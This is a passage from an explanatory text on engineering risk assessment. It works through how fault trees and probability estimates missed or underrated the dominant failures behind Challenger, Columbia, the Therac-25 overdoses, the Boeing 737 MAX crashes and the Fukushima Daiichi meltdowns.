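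Other people found the same record reassuring. According to a chart that NASA published with the commission's report, the primary ring had eroded in 6 of 171 field joints but had sealed effectively every time. Yet the chart also recorded soot behind the primary ring in two joints, which means that some gas had got past it. Officials pointed out that the worst erosion on the January flight was only a third as deep as the erosion that had made a ring fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers had not intended the rings to erode, so any erosion showed that they did not understand the joint.

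Feynman also examined NASA's formula for predicting erosion. Engineers had fitted it to data on a similar material, and some measurements were twice the value on the fitted curve. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible even if everything else in the formula was right.

On 28 January 1986, with a forecast joint temperature of 31°F, an O-ring in Challenger's right booster failed. Flame reached the external fuel tank, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

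The miss is hard to assign to a single class. NASA had the joint on its list, so the cut set was not omitted. Managers underrated it by a factor of about 1,000, partly because they still treated the rings as separate protections. The waiver suggests that NASA also found the hazard and did not act on it. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the managers had not knowingly broken the rules. They had followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk, and each flight that returned with eroded rings made erosion look more normal. On her account, managers failed to act because they had underrated the risk, and a procedure without probabilities did little to correct that.

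### The flights without damage

NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference on the evening before the launch. The participants compared the flights that had suffered damage and saw no apparent link between temperature and damage. Seven earlier flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, had some heat damage, erosion or soot in their field joints. Only the coldest and the warmest of the seven had two damaged joints.

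The flights without damage showed the pattern. The National Research Council's committee tabulated the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, leaving out one flight whose boosters were lost at sea.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage to a field joint |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If damage were unrelated to temperature, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about one time in 250. A teaching example from Montana State University gets a similar result by fitting a straight line to all the flights, although it says a straight line is the wrong model for counts of damaged joints.

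Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the same 23 flights in 1989. They fitted a logistic regression, which relates the probability of an event to another quantity by a curve that stays between 0 and 1. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent.

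Hoadley had also sat on the National Research Council's committee, whose appendix works through a similar calculation. If p is the probability that the primary ring in a given joint erodes, t the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and s the pressure of the leak test before launch in pounds per square inch, the fitted model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 7.8 − 0.17t + 0.0024s

The committee included leak-test pressure in the model because NASA had raised it over the years, and some engineers suspected that the test blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. Pressure had no detectable effect once temperature was in the model. At a test pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, the model gives a probability of erosion of about 0.13 at 60°F, 0.33 at 53°F and 0.95 at 31°F. The probabilities for the remaining steps came from counts of events on earlier flights, including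 damage to nozzle joints.

| Step at one joint, each given the one before | Probability at 31°F | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The primary ring erodes | 0.95 | Regression on 23 flights |
| Gas blows past the primary ring | 0.29 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| The secondary ring erodes | 0.29 | 2 of 7 cases |
| The secondary ring fails | unknown | No case before Challenger |

The second row shows that treating erosion and blow-by as independent would have been dangerous. In field joints, gas had got past only about 1.5 per cent of the rings that had not eroded.

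The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to 0.079. If the secondary ring then fails one time in four, the chance that at least one of the six field joints fails is 11 per cent. If it fails half the time, as the phrase "jump ball" suggests, the chance is 21 per cent. At 60°F, with the one-in-four assumption, the same formula gives a little under 2 per cent, close to the published estimate.

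These figures are uncertain. The coldest earlier flight was 22°F warmer than the forecast for Challenger's launch, so the estimate depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. The committee's 90 per cent interval for erosion at 31°F ran from 0.5 to 1. The last step of the calculation was a guess, and the committee called the whole calculation an illustration. The model also assumes that the six joints fail independently at a given temperature, and it covers only one route to failure. The analysts also knew how the accident had happened when they chose what to measure, though this matters less because engineers at Thiokol had raised the issue of temperature before the launch and the data were already in NASA's files.

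The estimate for the warmer day is almost as troubling as the one for the cold day. The chance of losing the shuttle through one type of joint was still 2 per cent, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure for losing it from any cause. Postponing the launch would probably have saved Challenger that week, but failure of the joint would have remained a dominant cut set on ordinary flights.

### The assessments of the 1990s

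After the accident NASA reviewed its lists, and the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686. The National Research Council's committee urged the agency to use numbers to decide which of them mattered. Many at NASA resisted because a full PRA was expensive and estimates based on judgement and sparse data seemed too subjective to trust.

Two trial studies made a case for the method. One covered the auxiliary power units, which drove the shuttle's hydraulic systems, and the other covered the equipment that pressurised the main fuel system. The analysts found that a small number of items carried most of the risk and that NASA's earlier reviews had missed several important failure scenarios. They also found that parts below Criticality 1 could account for up to 30 per cent of the risk. Adding power units did not always reduce the risk, because each one could also leak hydrazine, a fuel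 that can burn or explode.

The law then required NASA to commission an independent PRA of the shuttle's ascent before it could get approval to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter, which carried plutonium. The PRA's median estimate of the chance of losing the shuttle was 1 in 78. In 1995 analysts produced the first PRA to include the return to Earth as well. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, and Benjamin and colleagues report the central estimate as 1 in 131. An unpublished update in 1998 gave 1 in 234, but its analysts had not integrated the results for the different parts of the vehicle.

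A review panel that included Paté-Cornell examined the work in 2000. NASA had split it between the Johnson Space Center, which analysed the orbiter, and Marshall, which analysed the engines, boosters and external tank, and the two groups used different rules for what to include. Both began from Criticality 1 and 1R parts, even though the trial studies had shown that other parts mattered, and both seemed to assume that astronauts made almost no mistakes. They also assumed that the failure of any part they included would destroy the shuttle, which raised the estimate. The panel could not tell whether the total was too high or too low.

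Its main recommendation was a single model of the whole vehicle, because separate modules can miss a failure that spreads from one to another. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon gave the example of insulation coming off the external tank and striking the heat shield.

### Tiles, foam and Columbia

The example came from an earlier study, published in 1993. After several flights had returned with damaged heat-shield tiles, NASA commissioned Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck to estimate how much the tiles contributed to the risk of losing a shuttle. They estimated that the black tiles on the underside of the orbiter accounted for about 10 per cent of that risk, and that 15 per cent of these tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the tiles' share. A tile in the riskier group was therefore about 32 times as risky, on average, as one outside it, so inspectors could start with the riskiest tiles.

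Only two tiles had come off in flight by then. One had a weak bond, and debris, probably insulation from the external tank, had struck the other. Marshall looked after the tank and the Kennedy Space Center looked after the tiles, and the connection became clear only after a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck included debris strikes in their model, along with mistakes by the workers who attached the tiles, such as letting the adhesive dry before pressing a tile into place.

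On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam came off the external tank during Columbia's launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing through the hole, and all seven astronauts died.

The foam hit a panel of reinforced carbon, not a tile. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had found the source of the danger and the path from the tank to the heat shield, but their study did not cover the part that broke. The 1995 PRA had a related gap, because it left out micrometeoroids that might penetrate anything other than the tiles. The 1998 analysis treated the tank and the orbiter separately, so it was poorly suited to finding a failure that began in one and ended in the other.

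Benjamin and colleagues class Columbia and Challenger as risks that were known but underrated. NASA knew before 2003 that foam could damage the orbiter. Its managers had grown confident because earlier strikes had not destroyed a shuttle, and engineers had not properly tested the models of wing-edge damage across the full range of flight conditions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan assisted, saw the same pattern she had described with the O-rings.

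The loss of Columbia is weak evidence against the overall risk estimates of the 1990s. It happened on the 88th flight after Challenger's. The chance of at least one loss in 88 flights was 49 per cent at a risk of 1 in 131 per flight, and 31 per cent at 1 in 234. An analyst can come close to the right total risk and still rank the wrong scenarios highest, and NASA needed the right scenarios to know what to repair.

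On the day of the first launch after the Columbia accident, *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005) reported that the agency's risk estimate had more than doubled since before the accident. NASA's full-scope PRAs between 2003 and 2010 gave estimates from 1 in 61 to 1 in 90. When the program ended in 2011, shuttles had been lost on two of 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

### The first flight, seen from 2011

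As the programme ended, NASA's analysts applied their latest PRA to its early years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) combines that model with 30 years of flight experience to estimate the actual risk at each stage. It estimates that the risk on the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps, rather than falling steadily as engineers usually expect when they find and fix a new vehicle's faults. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the dominant causes, and it fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that it fell by about 40 per cent after the redesign that followed Challenger and by about 35 per cent after the changes that followed Columbia. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam in 1998, to comply with a federal directive, more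 debris struck the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent. A PRA completed just before that change would have been out of date within months.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the risk that a careful PRA would have given at the time. They took the retrospective model and lowered the probabilities of booster failure and debris damage to the values that seemed right after NASA had fixed both problems, as if neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what such a PRA would have given. By the 87th flight, the ratio had fallen to about three. If the true risk before Challenger was still near 1 in 12, the hypothetical PRA would have given about 1 in 60. That estimate would have left out most of the risk, but it would still have been more than 1,500 times the managers' figure.

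The factor of five depends on a judgement about what analysts in 1985 would have overlooked. They might have done better, since Weatherwax estimated 1 in 35 by giving more weight to past failures, or worse, if NASA had again told them to use its experts' figure for the boosters.

The 1 in 12 estimate may be too high, because the analysts had already seen both accidents when they set the probabilities. At that rate, the shuttle had about a one in eight chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, take the retrospective curve as the actual risk. They attribute much of the optimism of the earlier PRAs to their neglect of human causes, such as poor testing and unchallenged engineering mistakes, and proposed scoring a programme on those causes directly.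 In a trial on the Titan IV rocket, they predicted a failure rate of 4.5 per cent against an actual 6.7 per cent, but their scores for the individual causes differed considerably from what had gone wrong.

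## Software in the fault tree: Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX, 1982–2020

Software fails mainly because of engineering mistakes that went unchallenged. A well-designed valve can still stick after ten years because its parts wear, but software does not wear out. If nobody alters a program, any dangerous behaviour in its tenth year was already possible in its first. The behaviour appears when someone enters a sequence of commands that triggers it, or when a sensor sends a reading that the designers did not expect.

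Two copies of a program respond to the same input in the same way, so a backup copy protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. In 1996 the main and backup navigation units of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because both ran the same software on the same data. For a design mistake of this kind, the beta factor is close to 1, compared with 0.1 for the two pumps in the first section.

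The danger of a programming error also depends on the machine around the program. The same error that blew fuses in the Therac-20 radiation therapy machine killed patients in its successor, the Therac-25.

### A fault tree without programming errors

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling it in late 1982 and installed eleven. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, because the equipment that converted the beam to X-rays and evened them out absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

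The previous model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 with a fault tree. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware*, lists the analysis's assumptions. AECL said that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", and gave no justification for either number.

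These figures may have been reasonable for the hardware faults they apparently covered. But anyone reading the tree would have assumed that "Computer selects wrong mode" also covered software errors.

### Six overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25 overdosed six people. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They blamed one of the switches that monitored the turntable's position, although they found nothing wrong with it. They then redesigned that part of the machine, and in September 1985 the company told its customers that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

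Leveson suspects that AECL took a typical failure probability for a switch, about 10⁻⁵, and multiplied it by the probabilities for the other interlocks. Even if that calculation was right for the switch, it could not apply to the whole machine. Let H be the risk from hardware faults and S the risk from software:

risk before = H + S
risk after = H/100,000 + S

If, for illustration, hardware caused one overdose in ten, the change would cut the total risk by only 10 per cent.

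Three months later, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a modified machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that when the hospital asked AECL about the burn, the company replied with two pages of reasons why neither the machine nor its operator could have caused it. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the claimed improvement, so the estimate helped keep them from recognizing evidence that it was wrong.

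Investigators understood the software's role only after two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Both patients were due to receive electrons, but each time the operator typed "x" for X-ray by habit, moved the cursor back up to change it to "e", and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. The program had already accepted the prescription and begun setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register changes made during that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam at its X-ray settings.

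The first patient was prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and, because the strong beam had saturated its detectors, a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator, used to frequent harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed. This was an error of commission that a false reading encouraged, as at Three Mile Island. Both patients died from the overdoses.

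The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his machine tripped as often as three times a week when new students used it, then stopped tripping for months. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the error. The independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

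With P for the programming error, Q for a quick edit and I for failure of the independent interlocks, the cut sets were:

Therac-25, as analysed: wrong beam = computer hardware fault
Therac-25, at Tyler: wrong beam = P × Q
Therac-20: wrong beam = P × Q × I

The Tyler cut set formally contains two events, but P was present in every machine every day, so in practice an ordinary correction by an experienced typist was enough to complete it.

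The 1983 figure cannot represent the probability of this cut set. If 4 × 10⁻⁹ was an hourly rate and all eleven machines had run day and night from late 1982 to January 1987, the chance of at least one such failure would have been about one in 600, yet two occurred at Tyler within three weeks. The assessment omitted this cut set, which is unusually easy to confirm because AECL had stated the exclusion as an assumption.

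### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. It had larger engines and, in some conditions, a tendency to pitch its nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. When a sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

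Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS changed during development. Boeing had designed it for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules. During flight testing Boeing extended it to low speeds, because the aircraft behaved unacceptably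 as it approached a stall. The maximum stabiliser movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the low-speed version.

### One chance in ten million

Aircraft designers sort failures by their effects, and the category determines how rare a failure must be. In the safety assessment, a false activation of MCAS counted as "hazardous" in unusual parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the aircraft can fly. A hazardous failure must have a probability no higher than 10⁻⁷. The assessment met this limit partly by taking credit for how seldom an aircraft flies in those conditions:

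10⁻³ (aircraft in the unusual conditions) × 10⁻⁴ (system fails) = 10⁻⁷

The first factor, 10⁻³, let MCAS fail 1,000 times as often and still pass. The review panel said that this was not the industry's standard approach and that the figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. The factor also does not apply to an aircraft climbing normally after take-off, as both of those that crashed were. Boeing had classified the same failure in ordinary flight as "major", a lower category.

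That lower category depended on how quickly the pilots responded. FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before responding, and Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to correct. If uninterrupted, MCAS would move it 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

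The review panel found no study that supported the four-second pilot response time. The three-second part dated from 1968 or earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than this even when they expected the fault.

After the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made seven recommendations in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports the board's complaint that FAA guidance allowed assumptions about how crews would react without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect them. The false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and other alerts. NTSB chairman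 Robert Sumwalt said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

If F is a false activation and C is a crew that does not correct it in time, the cut sets were:

assumed: loss of aircraft = F × C, with C so unlikely that Boeing did not count it
actual: loss of aircraft = one false sensor reading, which caused F and made C likely

Suppose a sensor gives such a reading once in a million flight hours. If crews fail to correct the result one time in 1,000, an aircraft crashes this way once in a billion flight hours. If alarms and surprise make them fail half the time, a crash happens once in two million flight hours.

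Other safeguards were weaker than they looked. Pilots could cut electric power to the stabiliser and turn it by hand with a wheel, but the wheel becomes hard to turn when the aircraft is fast and far out of trim. The Ethiopian crew cut the power and then could not move the wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA group that set training requirements was not fully aware of what MCAS did.

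### How certification missed the sensor

The rules for a new version of an old aircraft require the manufacturer to assess each change and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside this assessment, even though they affected MCAS, because they were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them. The review panel recommended that the FAA also require manufacturers to examine the areas "affecting a change".

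Boeing's analysis included the false activation, so it underrated that cut set rather than omitting it. The crew's failure to respond is closer to an omission, because the analysis assumed the crew would respond. The criticism that Boeing treated the failures as independent is the least certain, because Boeing did not multiply the probability of false activation by a probability that the crew would fail to respond. The only multiplication on record used the probability of unusual flight conditions.

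Warnings preceded both crashes. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the stabiliser. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to respond. The FAA therefore knew of the danger four months before the second crash, but its remedy relied on the pilot response that the first crash had called into question.

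The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. In the corrected design, which it approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and normally acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. A false activation now requires both sensors to be wrong in similar ways, which a shared cause could still produce.

### Can software have a failure probability?

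One argument for assigning software errors a probability is that leaving them out sets it to zero, as AECL's 1983 analysis of the Therac-25 did. A program may respond to a given input the same way every time, but nobody knows which inputs it will receive, so there is a real probability that a task will trigger an error. Testers can set an upper limit on that probability. If a program handles N randomly chosen tasks without failing, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure probability per task is below about 3/N.

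AECL told users that it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, but it turned out to mean hours of use. Even if the software had not failed in that time, this would show only that its failure rate was below about one in 900 hours. Supporting a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 750 million hours without a failure.

After the accidents, AECL adopted a general rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software faults, based on the machine's record. If each of eleven machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, this rate would predict about two software failures a year, which is much closer to what had happened than the 1983 figures were. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, objects to using one rate for every kind of error and compares this to giving every possible fault in a car the same failure rate. It accepts, however, that the fault tree was useful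 for showing which single failures and combinations of failures were dangerous.

Among Borger's students in Chicago, the same program failed up to three times a week or not at all for months, depending on who was typing. A failure rate measured with one group of users is therefore also a poor guide to the rate with another. Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Testers can avoid this problem only if they know how people will use the machine, including the mistakes they will make.

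MCAS presents a harder problem because its software appears to have worked as designed, moving the stabiliser when it received a high angle-of-attack reading. An accurate estimate of the probability that the program would depart from its specification could have been close to zero and still missed the risk of a crash. Leveson and Turner had observed in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in software requirements, such as omitting a condition the software will meet, and few from coding errors like those in the Therac-25.

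### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, a software engineer, later developed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams the system as a set of human and automatic controllers, showing the commands each one gives and the information it receives. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous and how that situation could arise. The analysis covers component failures as well as controllers that respond correctly to false information about the aircraft.

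STPA sorts dangerous commands into four types, here applied to the two cases:

| Type of unsafe control action | Therac-25: beam on | 737 MAX: nose down |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Treatment does not start | MCAS does not act near a stall |
| Given when it is dangerous | Strong beam with the turntable in the electron position | MCAS acts when the true angle is normal |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Beam starts before an edit takes effect | MCAS acts again after the pilots have corrected it |
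| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Beam continues after the full dose | MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser past what is safe |

The second row leads to the questions that mattered, which are how the program determines the turntable's position or the angle of attack, and what happens if that information is wrong. The first row shows why reliability can be a poor measure of safety. Boeing's documents classed the loss of MCAS as "minor" and allowed it a probability of one in 1,000, but the aircraft crashed because MCAS operated when it should not have.

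The table is easy to fill in after the accidents, so it doesn't prove that an analyst would have found the same entries beforehand. STPA still depends on someone knowing the machine and its users well enough to recognise a dangerous situation. It also gives no frequencies, so it cannot show how likely an entry is or which of a hundred to fix first. Leveson considers leaving them out honest because she distrusts such numbers, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide which problems to fix.

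A fault tree can include an unsafe command without an estimate of how often it occurs. Leveson and Turner recommend treating software as a single component and never letting one software error cause a disaster. An analyst can give the command a probability of 1 and see what else must fail before someone is hurt. On the Therac-20 the independent interlocks would also have had to fail, but on the Therac-25 at Tyler nothing else had to. AECL could have learned this in 1983 without knowing about the error in its program. After the accidents, a consultant inspected the code but could not establish high confidence in the functions that controlled the beam's energy and scanning, so AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

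## Fukushima Daiichi and the omitted tsunami, 1999–2014

A backup is useless if the event that disables the main system disables it too. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. Most of the generators, and nearly all the electrical panels that distributed their power, stood where one flood could reach them. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and the cores of three reactors melted.

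### What TEPCO assessed

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had estimated the core damage frequency of each reactor, or "unit". *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), collects the results for four units. The last column gives the share of that frequency due to station blackout, the loss of all alternating current from both the grid and the plant's own generators.

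| Unit | Year of estimate | Core damage per reactor-year | Share from station blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6% |
| 2 | 2001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 44% |
| 3 | 2006 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16% |
| 4 | 2008 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 25% |

The higher figure in the first section, about one in a million, comes from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). Its committee relied on discussions in Tokyo because TEPCO's assessments had not been translated into English. The IAEA's figures come from the safety reviews of the individual reactors and are probably more reliable.

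Either way, TEPCO's estimates were very low. Rasmussen's team had estimated 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Peach Bottom, a General Electric reactor of similar design. According to the IAEA, TEPCO's figures were at least 100 times lower than the world average for such reactors, and nobody investigated the difference.

TEPCO's analysts considered only internal events, such as equipment failures. They left out earthquakes and tsunamis, fires and floods that start inside the plant, accidents in the pools that hold used fuel, and accidents at several reactors at once. This was normal practice in Japan. The government's Nuclear Safety Commission had asked only for assessments of internal events, and in 2003 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), left even those to the owners' discretion. NISA asked for earthquake assessments in 2006, but TEPCO had not finished the one for Fukushima Daiichi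 by 2011.

The narrow scope helps explain why a blackout seemed unlikely. TEPCO's analysts gave outside power a 95 per cent chance of returning within 30 minutes, and assumed that a reactor that lost power could draw it from its neighbour. Rasmussen's team had allowed a one in five chance that power at Surry would still be off after about an hour. TEPCO's assumptions may be reasonable after an ordinary grid fault, but not after a disaster that damages the region's power lines and every reactor on the site.

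TEPCO built the same assumptions into its emergency plans. Operators had no procedure for venting a reactor's containment without electricity, compressed air or light. The analysts nevertheless estimated only about a one in 500 chance that operators would fail to vent it by hand.

### Water in the basement

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm and a rising tide in the Gironde estuary drove water over the dyke around the Le Blayais nuclear plant in France. The water spread through underground passages into rooms that the designers had expected to stay dry. Reactor 1 lost one of its two sets of essential cooling-water pumps, and reactors 1 and 2 both lost their low-pressure emergency injection and containment spray pumps. The storm also cut some of the plant's outside power, but the diesel generators worked and no core was damaged. The owner, Électricité de France, had already concluded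 that the dyke needed raising but had postponed the work.

The flood at Le Blayais was a precursor to Fukushima Daiichi because it disabled equipment at more than one reactor, and the storm that caused it also disrupted the power supply. An assessment that treated each reactor separately and excluded floods could not represent either effect.

Fukushima Daiichi had its own smaller precursor in 1991, when a corroded pipe in the basement of Unit 1's turbine building leaked seawater at 20 cubic metres an hour. The water got through a door and cable openings into a room that housed an emergency generator. Based on that leak, the IAEA reasons that floods would disable the generators, batteries and switchgear in such basements at least once in 1,000 reactor-years.

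That figure is rough. The six reactors had operated for about 200 reactor-years by 2011, so one leak suggests a flooded generator room about once in 200 reactor-years. The IAEA's estimate implies that one such flood in five would spread to everything else, and no data support that fraction. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, internal floods would still contribute about 250 times Unit 1's reported total. Even without considering tsunamis, an assessment of burst pipes could have shown that the basements were the plant's weak point.

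### From 3.1 metres to 15.7

When TEPCO obtained its permit for the first reactor in 1966, engineers commonly based a plant's design tsunami on historical records. TEPCO used the wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake, which had raised the sea to 3.1 metres at a port 50 kilometres south of the site. This height and those below use the same local reference level. TEPCO put the seawater pumps on ground at 4 metres, the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres. It chose the 10-metre level mainly to limit the cost of pumping cooling water uphill.

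The Pacific plate slides beneath Japan at the Japan Trench. Large earthquakes had occurred farther north along the trench, but the records showed no great earthquake in the part that faces Fukushima. Japanese engineers concluded from this gap that they need not assume an earthquake there. However, the records covered only a few hundred years, while designers of nuclear plants usually aim to withstand events that recur about once in 10,000 years.

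| Year | Basis of the calculation | Highest water level | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Made it the design height |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised seawater pump equipment |
| 2008 | Earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 15.7 m | Asked for a review of the method |
| 2008–09 | Repeat of a tsunami in the year 869 | 9.2 m | Planned further surveys |
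| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, newer seabed data | 6.1 m | Raised seawater pump equipment |
| 2011 | Observed | 15.5 m | |

In 2002 TEPCO ran 145 simulations that varied the earthquakes in the civil engineers' standard list. The list had no source in the trench opposite the plant, so none of the simulations included an earthquake there.

A government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, held that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. It had not modelled the resulting waves, so in 2008 TEPCO calculated them by assuming that the source of the 1896 tsunami lay farther south, off Fukushima. The calculated water level was 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres. This was within 20 centimetres of the level in 2011, partly by luck, because the real earthquake was much larger and several trains of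 waves from different parts of the fault reached the plant almost together. But a much less accurate calculation would still have shown water among the buildings.

TEPCO's calculation for the tsunami of 869 gave a less alarming height of at most 9.2 metres, enough to flood the seawater pumps but not to reach the main buildings. Researchers had found sediment from that tsunami on the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and in 2001 estimated that such tsunamis recur every 800 to 1,100 years. Drilling near TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced such sediment at two of five sites, and the company proposed further surveys.

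TEPCO had also worked on probabilities. In 2006 it presented a trial calculation to an international conference, in which a tsunami exceeded 10 metres at the site once in 100,000 to one million years. To use such a result in a PRA, an analyst combines the frequency of each water level with the chance that it leads to core damage:

core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of water level h) × P(core damage, given h)

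At Units 1 to 4, the chance of core damage rose steeply once the water passed 10 metres, because it could then run into the basements. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. The frequency of core damage from tsunamis is therefore close to the frequency of tsunamis above 10 metres, which is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per year on TEPCO's trial figures. That is 6 to 260 times the totals TEPCO reported for those four reactors.

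The tsunami would thus have been the dominant cut set by TEPCO's own numbers. The company saw the calculation as a test of the method and did not accept its result as the real frequency. It had reason for caution, but leaving tsunamis out of the risk assessment in effect assigned them a frequency of zero, which was harder to defend.

### 11 March 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. The other three units were already shut down for maintenance.

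Seven transmission lines connected the plant to the grid. One was out of service, and the earthquake cut off the others. Six of the seven ran to the same substation, some of them on shared pylons, and the collapse of a single pylon cut both lines to Units 5 and 6. TEPCO had taken one of the 13 diesel generators out of service for inspection. The other 12 started as designed and supplied the plant until the tsunami arrived, less than an hour after the earthquake.

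The water submerged the motors of the seawater pumps, which most of the generators needed for cooling. It then flooded the generators and switchgear in the basements of the turbine buildings. At Units 1, 2 and 4 it also disabled the batteries, which powered the instruments and some of the valves. Unit 3's batteries were on a slightly higher floor and kept working until they ran down.

At Unit 1, the loss of battery power caused a control circuit to signal valves to close on the isolation condenser, a system that could cool the reactor without pumps. The staff in the emergency centre believed the condenser was still working, so they were slow to restore cooling, and the core melted. The operators had trained on a simulator of Unit 3, which had no isolation condenser. The cores of Units 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

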